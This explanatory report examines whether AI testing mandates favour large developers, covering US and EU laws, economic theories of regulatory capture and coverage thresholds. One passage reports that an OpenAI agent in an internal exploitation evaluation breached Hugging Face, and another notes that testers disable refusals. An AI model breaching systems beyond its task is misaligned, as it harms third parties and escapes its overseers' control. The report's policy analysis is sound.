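# Do AI testing mandates favour large developers? Compliance burden, barriers to entry and regulatory capture

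## What evaluation mandates are and what the critics say

An evaluation mandate legally requires an AI developer to test a model, or have someone else test or audit it, and to document or report the result. The European Union included such requirements in its AI Act in 2024. California and New York passed narrower laws in 2025, Illinois followed in 2026, and Congress debated a national version throughout the second half of 2026. Supporters want to know, before a model reaches the public, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Critics say the mandates favour large developers because they cost small companies more than large ones, discourage the release of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), and let the leading labs write the rules for their own competitors. Economists call this last problem regulatory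 capture, in which an industry deliberately acts to turn regulation to its own benefit and against the public interest.

### The tests, and what a mandate adds to them

Most of the dispute concerns dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. A tester picks a harm, works out the steps needed to cause it, and gives the model tasks that stand in for those steps. For a cyberattack, the tasks might be to find a software flaw, write code that exploits it, and move through a practice network. Testers often switch off the model's refusals and give it tools, to find out what a determined user could get it to do. They compare the results with a danger threshold, and the developer decides whether to add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead.

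This work needs specialist staff and a secure place to do it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI traced the breach to "an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The tests also require a judgment about what counts as dangerous. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief of November 2023, warned that putting a term like "dangerous capabilities" into practice is neither self-evident nor value-neutral, and is sometimes not technically feasible.

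Developers can do all of this without a law. Twenty AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments around the Seoul summit of May 2024. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 also relies on voluntary cooperation. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

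A company that tests voluntarily can choose its tests, keep the results private and stop when the work becomes expensive. A mandate removes some or all of those choices. Part of the case for mandates is companies' record under voluntary testing. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

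Mandates also vary in strength. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 require developers to disclose their precautions but let them decide whether to release a model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would make developers submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take up to 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A licence is stricter still, because nobody may build or release the model without permission. Much of today's criticism of mandates began as criticism of licences, and not all of it applies to a duty to test and publish.

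### The usual chain of duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in mid-2026. Four duties appear in all nine: the developer writes a safety framework, assesses each model's risks, takes measures against the risks it finds, and publishes the framework, usually with commercial secrets removed. Many of the texts also require developers to keep records, typically for the life of the model plus five years (ten years in the EU), and to report incidents to the authorities. The state bills usually set a deadline of 15 days for incident reports, or 24 hours where there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The duties also include submitting to an audit.

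Testing mandates are weakest on outside evaluation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required outside evaluators, but the requirement was dropped amid fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar clause to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that model providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, requires outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the provider cannot find adequate experts. Industry objected that even this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

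### From licensing to SB 1047

The criticism took its present form in 2023, in response to a proposal from OpenAI, the largest lab. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted by Brookings, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a similar position. Critics pointed out that an established company was asking the government to control entry to its own market.

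The best-known reply came that June in *Why AI Will Save the World* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who borrowed a story that economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he wrote, the sincere worriers are the Baptists and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen allowed that the worriers may be right and still serve as cover for the bootleggers. His evidence was an analogy to the Dodd-Frank banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew, but this is weak proof that the law caused their growth. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also invests in the kind of company he wanted to protect.

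Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful case the same month in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, beginning with enforcement. Training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open-source language models, cost less than $1 million to train. They argued that regulators would therefore have to police more people every year, and that licensing would gain "a few years" at most. It would also confine advanced models to a handful of companies, so thousands of applications would share the same security flaws and a few firms would shape what chatbots may say. They added that lobbying for licences could count as regulatory capture, since success would give the companies more influence in later policy debates.

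They wanted academics, companies and non-profit groups to develop and evaluate advanced models openly instead. The Stanford brief also doubted the value of an AI super-regulator but favoured incident reports and third-party audits with government oversight. Several of the strongest early critics of licensing therefore supported testing. Free-market writers took a different position. Reason (2023) opposed any new AI agency and objected to licences because they "favor large companies that can spend large sums of money engaging with the bureaucracy".

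In California, the argument became a fight over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered new models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. It would have required a safety framework, risk assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 72 hours. Developers would also have had to keep control over their models and over derivatives that others made from them, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill also placed duties on operators of computing clusters and on auditors.

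The shutdown clause was among the most controversial, and no later state bill that CSIS examined contains it. The clause and the duty over derivatives worried developers who publish model weights, because they cannot recall or switch off a copy on somebody else's machine. Others objected to the bill's breadth. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

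Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passage of his veto message that CSIS reproduces, he wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. Critics who worry about small developers make nearly the opposite complaint, and legislators have since faced conflicting demands about which models to cover.

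Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended burdens proportional to risk and to a developer's resources, with thresholds to exempt some companies. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and RAISE, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, are much lighter than SB 1047. They drop the shutdown power and the duties on computing providers, and aim their main obligations at developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Critics who raise the objections to SB 1047 against these laws have to show that those objections still apply.

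### The federal proposals of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The Trump administration, which had opposed state AI laws, briefly considered a review that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe", in the words of Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council. The June order provided only for voluntary access.

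Members of Congress proposed going further. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, whose safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require the companies that train the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The two introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Commentary, including the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026),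 tied the FRONTIER Act to the breach, but the bill's main ideas were already in the June draft.

The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers of the next Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote, citing Politico, that by December 1 Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

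### Today's critics

Opposition is broad, and the critics want different things. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance told the frontier companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", and that they should not ask the government for regulation. A column in Townhall, a conservative site, used his remarks to argue that federal rules would make open-source development effectively impossible. Days earlier, Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) had noted that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed a slower pace of development, and called the likely result a "regulatory moat". Neither column addresses the tiers in the FRONTIER Act, which put the heaviest duties on the largest firms. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the conservative newsletter amuse on X, does address them. It concedes that "a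 garage lab does not walk into a federal licensing board on day one" and directs its criticism at the supply of approved assessors.

Free-market think tanks and trade groups complain more about the number of rulebooks than about testing. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could do good if it overrides state law, and calls a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in December that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses.

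Investors and open-source developers make open weights their priority. On its site, a16z, Andreessen Horowitz asks for a framework that "protects open source". On July 24, 2026 it signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch, and by August 3 there were more than 270, including the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

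The letter's signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not mention testing mandates, although people cite the letter as a protest against AI rules in general. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and ask for public investment in shared evaluation tools. In *Open letters about AI development*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to head off a ban or limit on open weights, and thought the worry about such restrictions reasonable. Several of the richest companies in the industry signed in support of openness, which complicates Andreessen's account.

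### Four separate claims

"Mandates favour big labs" packs together four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

The first criticism is that testing costs weigh more on small firms. It depends on fixed compliance costs, which are about the same for small and large firms. Suppose a set of evaluations costs $2 million for any developer. That adds 2 percent to a $100 million training run and 0.2 percent to a $1 billion run. The usual reply is that the rules reach only companies that can afford them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this case for thresholds set by computing power, on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that they do so once or twice a year, and that compliance would be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development". Both sides can be right, since 2 percent is a small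 fraction but ten times the larger rival's share. To settle the matter, it would help to know what tests and audits actually cost, how many smaller firms the laws cover, and whether new firms kept entering other industries after similar rules.

A mandate might discourage open release even if complying with it cost little. A developer that must monitor a model, or answer for what others do with it, has a reason to keep the weights private. But many open models are too small for the rules to cover. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the Qwen3.5 family, released that February with versions that run on a user's own machine, to show how such models may fall below the thresholds that trigger the EU's main obligations. Evidence that a rule discourages open release would be a change in what developers release, and where, after it takes effect, compared with developers or regions it doesn't cover.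 A fall in open releases alone would not show that the rule was the cause, because companies also close their models for commercial reasons, and Anthropic held back Mythos before Washington had settled on even a voluntary review.

Established firms clearly have some part in shaping the rules. CSIS found largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, advising governments on every framework it studied. Advising governments is not enough to establish regulatory capture, which requires that a company asked for a clause, got it, and gained from it at the public's expense. Lobbying records, successive drafts of bills and the membership of standards bodies can show whether that happened. On a first reading, the drafts of RAISE and SB 53 fit the capture claim poorly, because industry pressure removed outside audits. A law that large firms have weakened may still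 suit them, but it does not keep small firms out in the way Andreessen described.

Access to testers is the least discussed of the four. All five companies with CAISI agreements are large or very well funded. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. If the law required an assessment that only a few bodies could perform, a small developer might wait months behind bigger customers, even if the fee were low. Waiting times, prices and the number of approved assessors would show whether that happens, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, examine the assessor market every year. Access is already unequal under voluntary testing, so that is the baseline for judging a mandate. A mandate could widen the gap, or narrow it if it included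 a right to be tested.

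## Economic theory: how a testing rule could help or hurt large firms

Economists worked out most of the reasoning behind these claims long before large language models existed. Some of their models explain why an industry might welcome a rule that looks like a burden, and others explain how a rule that screens products can leave buyers, and even some newcomers, better off. The models differ in their assumptions about who pays, what customers can see and what officials want, and much of the AI dispute is about which assumptions hold.

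### Why an industry might seek regulation

Economists used to see regulation as the government's way of fixing market failures. George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022). In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) then proposed that industries usually acquire their own regulation and benefit from it. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

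Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. Governments can compel people, which firms cannot, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Because subsidies attract newcomers who then share the money, Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry.

The sellers are politicians, who need votes and money. Households have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a few dollars, while firms that stand to gain millions will pay for campaigns and lobbying. In Stigler's account, oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He thought voters would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but they choose between parties and rarely get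 to decide single policies.

Stigler looked for signs of this bargain in specific rules. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with trains. Protecting the roads would hardly explain that difference. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, railway hauls were longer and highways were better, all as he had predicted. His study of occupational licensing gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

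Stigler's theory concerns conflict between an industry and the public, so it only partly supports the idea that large firms use regulation against small ones. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. He showed that under oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. He considered this pattern typical of industries with many firms, whereas only a few companies build frontier AI models. Even so, an AI law that exempts smaller developers fits his theory about as well as one that burdens them.

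### Why the industry does not get everything

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, doubted that a single group would win outright. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a model of an official who wants the largest possible political majority. The majority is

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

where N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from the rule, f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the official, and h is the probability that one of the losers opposes the official. A larger transfer from losers to beneficiaries raises both probabilities. The official increases it until the support gained from a little more equals the opposition provoked.

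Suppose the transfer takes the form of a higher price. A small cut from the price that maximises the industry's profit costs the firms almost nothing, but customers notice it. The official therefore always stops short of that price, even if the industry is much better organised than its customers. Peltzman also showed that an official can treat members of the same group differently. Some consumers may get a subsidised price, and some producers may lose even though most gain. The model is compatible with a law that puts duties on only the largest AI developers, and also with one that gives those firms some of what they want.

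Peltzman also considered what happens when an industry's fixed costs rise. An unregulated monopolist would keep its price the same, because the price that maximises profit has not changed. The official in Peltzman's model lets the price rise, so that consumers bear part of the loss. This result applies only loosely to AI testing laws, which do not set prices. Legislators who wanted to ease the burden on developers would have to use other means, such as longer deadlines or permission to withhold commercial secrets.

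He expected officials to gain less from regulating an industry with a few competing firms than from regulating a monopoly or a highly competitive industry, because the price already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. Frontier AI looks like an industry with a few competing firms. He also expected fast growth to attract regulation because it gives officials more to distribute, which makes AI an obvious target in that respect.

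### Bootleggers, Baptists and simple rules

Marc Andreessen borrowed his story about Baptists and bootleggers from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Yandle had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected to teach regulators some economics but found that many already knew it. He also found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in removing them.

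Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes an alliance between these two groups in support of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Regulators were content too, because such laws were easy to administer. According to the Cato Institute, he concluded that "durable social regulation" evolves when two different groups demand it, one with a moral argument (the Baptists) and one with an economic interest (the bootleggers). The account leaves open whether the moral argument is right. It also fits almost any popular rule, since almost all of them have a sincere supporter and a firm that gains. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

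Yandle assumed that regulators try to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement easy and not annoy legislators. Simple, uniform rules leave them fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. He gave the example of petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. An AI regulator could likewise impose one set of tests on every developer because that is easy to check and sounds fair. Small developers would then pay more in proportion to their size, even if no large company had lobbied for the rule.

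Yandle did not expect these alliances to last forever. Technology can change so much that the rules that once protected firms start to constrain them, and the firms then ask for reform. AI developers change their methods quickly, so an incumbent that helps to write today's tests into law may regret it.

### When higher costs help the incumbent

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) examined how a firm could profit by making its competitors less efficient. Antitrust lawyers had concentrated on predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a rival gives up. This is expensive, and the firm may never earn the later profits. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, because a rival with higher costs sells less even if it stays in business. Salop and Scheffman mentioned mandatory product standards, which might exclude rivals while being "virtually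 costless to the predator".

Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $10 million on testing. An incumbent with 10 million paying customers pays $1 per customer, and a newer firm with 500,000 customers pays $20. Both charge $100 a year. If the newer firm made a $12 profit per customer before the law, testing turns that into an $8 loss, and the firm closes or never enters the market.

The incumbent has also spent $10 million on its own test, so it gains only if its rival's exit is worth more than that. If it can now raise its price by $3 without losing customers, it takes in another $30 million and is $20 million better off. A 50-cent increase would leave it $5 million worse off. It might instead gain the rival's customers, but even if all 500,000 switch, it has to make a $20 profit on each to cover the cost of its test.

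The incumbent in this example gains when the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman reach the same condition in a model with one dominant firm and many small competitors. Their equations for supply and demand imply that raising costs pays if

(rise in small firms' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in the leader's average cost) > 1 + e ÷ [(1 − s) × k]

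Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. Here s is the leader's market share, e is how strongly customers cut their purchases when prices rise, and k is how strongly the small firms' output responds to price. With a market share of 60 percent, e at 0.5 and k at 2, the right-hand side is about 1.6. For the leader to gain, a rule that adds $1 to its average cost then has to add more than about $1.60 to its rivals' marginal cost. If e is 2, the threshold rises to $3.50. If all customers would leave at the slightest price rise, the leader cannot gain. An AI company whose customers can easily switch to an open-weight model outside the law's scope is close to that position.

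Testing before release fits this model awkwardly because it is a fixed cost and does not make the next customer more expensive to serve. A small firm that pays for the test and stays in business would sell as much as before, so the incumbent gains nothing from that firm's higher costs. The incumbent can gain only if other firms leave or never enter, which Salop and Scheffman also allow for. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, observe that the traditional literature on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. That literature is therefore a better guide to safeguards that cost money with every use, such as monitoring what customers ask a model to do.

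Salop and Scheffman also found that a rule raising every firm's costs equally can increase profits across an industry. This requires barriers to entry, customers who will not buy much less at a higher price, and marginal costs that rise by more than average costs. Monitoring might meet the last condition. A fixed testing bill does not, because it raises average costs but not marginal costs.

The $20 figure also depends on the assumptions that the newer firm stays small and that every firm has to test. Investors who expect the newer firm to reach 5 million customers would count the cost as $2 per customer and might pay for the test in advance. The rule would then mainly exclude firms that cannot raise the money. If the law exempts the newer firm, only the incumbent has to pay for testing, and the mandate puts the large firm at a disadvantage.

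### When a standard repairs the market

In all these models the rule raises costs without improving the product. Salop and Scheffman note that the calculation changes if the rule makes buyers want the product more, because the extra demand may make up for the higher price. Hayne Leland explored that possibility in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), building on George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not.

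Imagine that half the AI services on sale are good and half are poor. A good one is worth $100 to a customer and costs $70 to supply, and a poor one is worth $20 and costs $10. Customers who cannot tell them apart will pay up to $60, the average value. Good suppliers lose money at that price and withdraw. Customers learn to expect poor services and will pay no more than $20. If a test keeps the poor services out, customers will pay up to $100 and the good suppliers return.

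The small developer from the earlier example, which spends $20 per customer on testing, now has total costs of $90 per customer. The test lets it sell a good service, which it could not have done otherwise, and leaves room for a profit. But the incumbent's costs are only $71 per customer, and if it charges $85, the small developer stays out. The same test can therefore open a market to good products and still leave most of it to the largest supplier.

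Leland found that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, although they are not generally the best solution. He also found that an industry which sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because a strict standard keeps out competitors and the industry ignores the loss to customers who would have accepted something cheaper. His findings support both the case for a standard and the critics' worry about who writes it. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising his model, reports that certification would probably work better than licensing. Under certification, a firm may still sell an untested product, and customers can decide whether the certificate is worth paying for.

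Later work narrowed the result. Metzger, in an FTC working paper, confirmed that hidden quality can cause a "lemons market". But under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, he found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, and so rejected Leland's claim that licensing would always help. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* goes further and models a market where a minimum standard lowers overall welfare by reducing the supply of skilled workers. In that model, better information helps customers but also raises skilled workers' pay, so these workers have an incentive to disclose it without a law. If that reasoning held for AI, good developers would publish their test results voluntarily. The patchy record of voluntary testing is evidence against this.

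Leland's argument is also harder to apply to dangerous capability evaluations, because its buyers want to know whether a product will serve them well. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons protects people who may never use the model, and a customer who wants help with spreadsheets may have no reason to pay more for a model that passed. The case for such tests rests on harm to outsiders, like the case for pollution rules. Customers have more reason to value tests of reliability, or of whether an AI agent can break into the systems around it.

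### Approval that favours large firms without capture

*Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010), by Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff, models product approval, in which a regulator decides when a product may go on sale. Because buyers know that the regulator can reject products, approval can raise their confidence in the ones on sale and increase demand, including for products from companies they do not know.

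In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter asked why regulators often seem to favour established firms. He modelled an agency that learns about a product over time and responds to political pressure, and showed that older and larger firms may get approval sooner even when no firm has captured the agency. Familiarity could have this effect because an agency that fears approving something dangerous waits until it has settled its doubts, and it has fewer doubts about a company whose earlier products turned out well. A newcomer with an equally safe product would wait longer.

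Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review models before release, which could delay new developers more than established ones. OpenAI's tenth model might pass quickly, for example, while a start-up's first might take the full review period. Faster reviews for big companies would not be evidence of capture, but the start-up's longer wait would still be a barrier to entry. The Act's deadline for reviews would at least limit that wait.

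### What counts as capture

Carpenter and the historian David Moss set out a strict test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Regulation is captured only if it consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and the industry's own intent and action are the cause. Anyone claiming capture therefore needs some account of what the public interest required, as well as evidence of what the industry wanted and did. Under this test, a law that happens to suit large companies is not evidence enough of capture, and successful lobbying for a change that improved the law does not count as capture.

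Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture much more broadly, as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Nearly every AI law would qualify, because companies commented on nearly every draft. Dal Bó also gives a narrower sense, in which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Much of the disagreement about AI rules comes from critics who find capture in the broad sense and then draw conclusions that require the strict one.

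The strict test also covers what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep competitors out. The removal of outside audits from RAISE under industry pressure could be an example if the audits were worth their cost. "Capture" can therefore describe large companies blocking useful rules or writing harmful ones, and people worried about one want the opposite remedy from people worried about the other.

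According to Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is especially open to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Dickinson adds that officials lack technical staff and knowledge of how companies use the technology, so they ask the companies, which describe their own methods as best practice. A rule based on those methods then burdens competitors that have fewer resources or build their systems differently.

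Dickinson's main example is California's privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, and lobbyists softened the text. Dickinson argues that large technology companies also absorbed the compliance costs more easily than small ones. But he accepts that the law expanded users' rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. By his own account, the public gained something and much of the industry's effort went into weakening the law, so it is an uncertain example of capture in the strict sense. It does not support his conclusion that the choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be".

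Dickinson prefers to let courts apply existing law on fraud, negligence and defective products. This would spare small developers the cost of testing before release, but lawsuits also cost a small company more in proportion to its size. The companies' advantage in knowledge could also be an argument for public testing, because officials who run their own evaluations have less need to rely on what developers tell them. A mandate that gives the government access to models might therefore reduce the risk that Metcalf and Dickinson describe.

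The table sets out what each theory would lead an observer to expect from a testing mandate.

| Theory | Who supports the rule | How its cost scales | What happens to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler: acquired regulation | An organised industry with a lot to gain | Small firms may get easier terms | Falls, because the industry seeks control over entry |
| Peltzman: shared gains | A mixed coalition; officials give no group everything | Officials divide it among groups, and consumers bear part | Falls, but the industry gets less than a cartel would want |
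| Yandle: bootleggers and Baptists | Sincere campaigners and the firms that profit | Regulators prefer uniform duties, which can weigh more on small firms | Falls where the rule protects existing firms |
| Salop and Scheffman: raising rivals' costs | A dominant firm whose price can rise by more than its average cost | More per customer for rivals | Falls; some rivals shrink or leave |
| Leland: minimum standards | Good suppliers whom buyers cannot recognise; an industry setting its own standard wants it too strict | Heaviest for suppliers of poor products | Poor suppliers leave and good ones may enter |
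| Carpenter: approval without capture | No industry support needed | Longer waits for newer, smaller firms | Slower for newcomers, although higher confidence may increase demand |

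## Who the AI laws cover: thresholds by compute, revenue and spending

A testing rule's effect on small rivals' costs depends first on whether they have to follow it. Every frontier AI law so far applies its heaviest duties only above a threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and entity-based thresholds on the company's characteristics, such as its revenue or spending on AI. Many laws combine the two.

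Converting operations into money makes the thresholds easier to picture. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a commonly used precision. At half that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $110 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. On the same assumptions, 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million, so a well-funded start-up can reach the European threshold long before the American one.

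| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models (guideline: over 10^23 operations); presumed systemic risk above 10^25 | General-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply to new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
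| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute; expensive modified versions | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the model's compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
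| New York RAISE Act as passed | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute; some models distilled from these | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million | Superseded by the amendments |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
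| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, on the California pattern | Safety framework, incident reports, outside audit | Civil fines | Enacted 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Over 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Rise with the tier, from publication to independent verification | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order | In committee; redraft under way |

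American legislators have shifted from thresholds based on the model towards thresholds based on the company. Under SB 1047, a start-up with no sales that spent $100 million on one model would have owed the same duties as Google. The New York legislature passed a similar rule, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), the amendments that Governor Hochul agreed to when she signed the act on December 19 brought it closer to the California law. Revenue replaced spending on compute as the main test, so a young company with a large budget but little revenue would no longer owe the heaviest duties.

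The duties also became lighter. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law gives developers longer to report incidents than SB 1047 would have, and drops a requirement to disclose details of testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a general shift in state bills after SB 1047 towards transparency and away from liability.

Penalties often make less allowance for small companies than the coverage thresholds do. The EU caps fines at 3 percent of turnover for a very large company, but at €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover, for a company with €50 million in turnover. The FRONTIER Act sets the same daily maximum for a start-up in its lowest tier as for a company with billions in revenue. SB 1047 scaled better because it tied fines to the cost of training the model. A regulator or court would normally take a company's size into account when setting a fine,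 but an investor also has to consider the maximum.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, has the most detailed tiers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

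The transparency report must include any catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its safety framework, but the bill requires a framework only from larger companies. The bill mainly requires smaller frontier developers to publish information, and one that had never tested for dangerous capabilities could apparently comply with a report that lists no tests.

The duty to test applies to "large frontier developers". These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development over the previous 36 months. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, assesses each model against them and uses a third party to check its work. It must also hire an independent auditor every year and report regularly on risks from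 models it uses internally.

Large developers must also register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee. A company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model without a current registration faces a fine of $10,000 a day. Registration resembles the licence that critics opposed in 2023, but a company files its ownership and contact details and can continue operating. The registration clause does not require an official to approve the company or its model.

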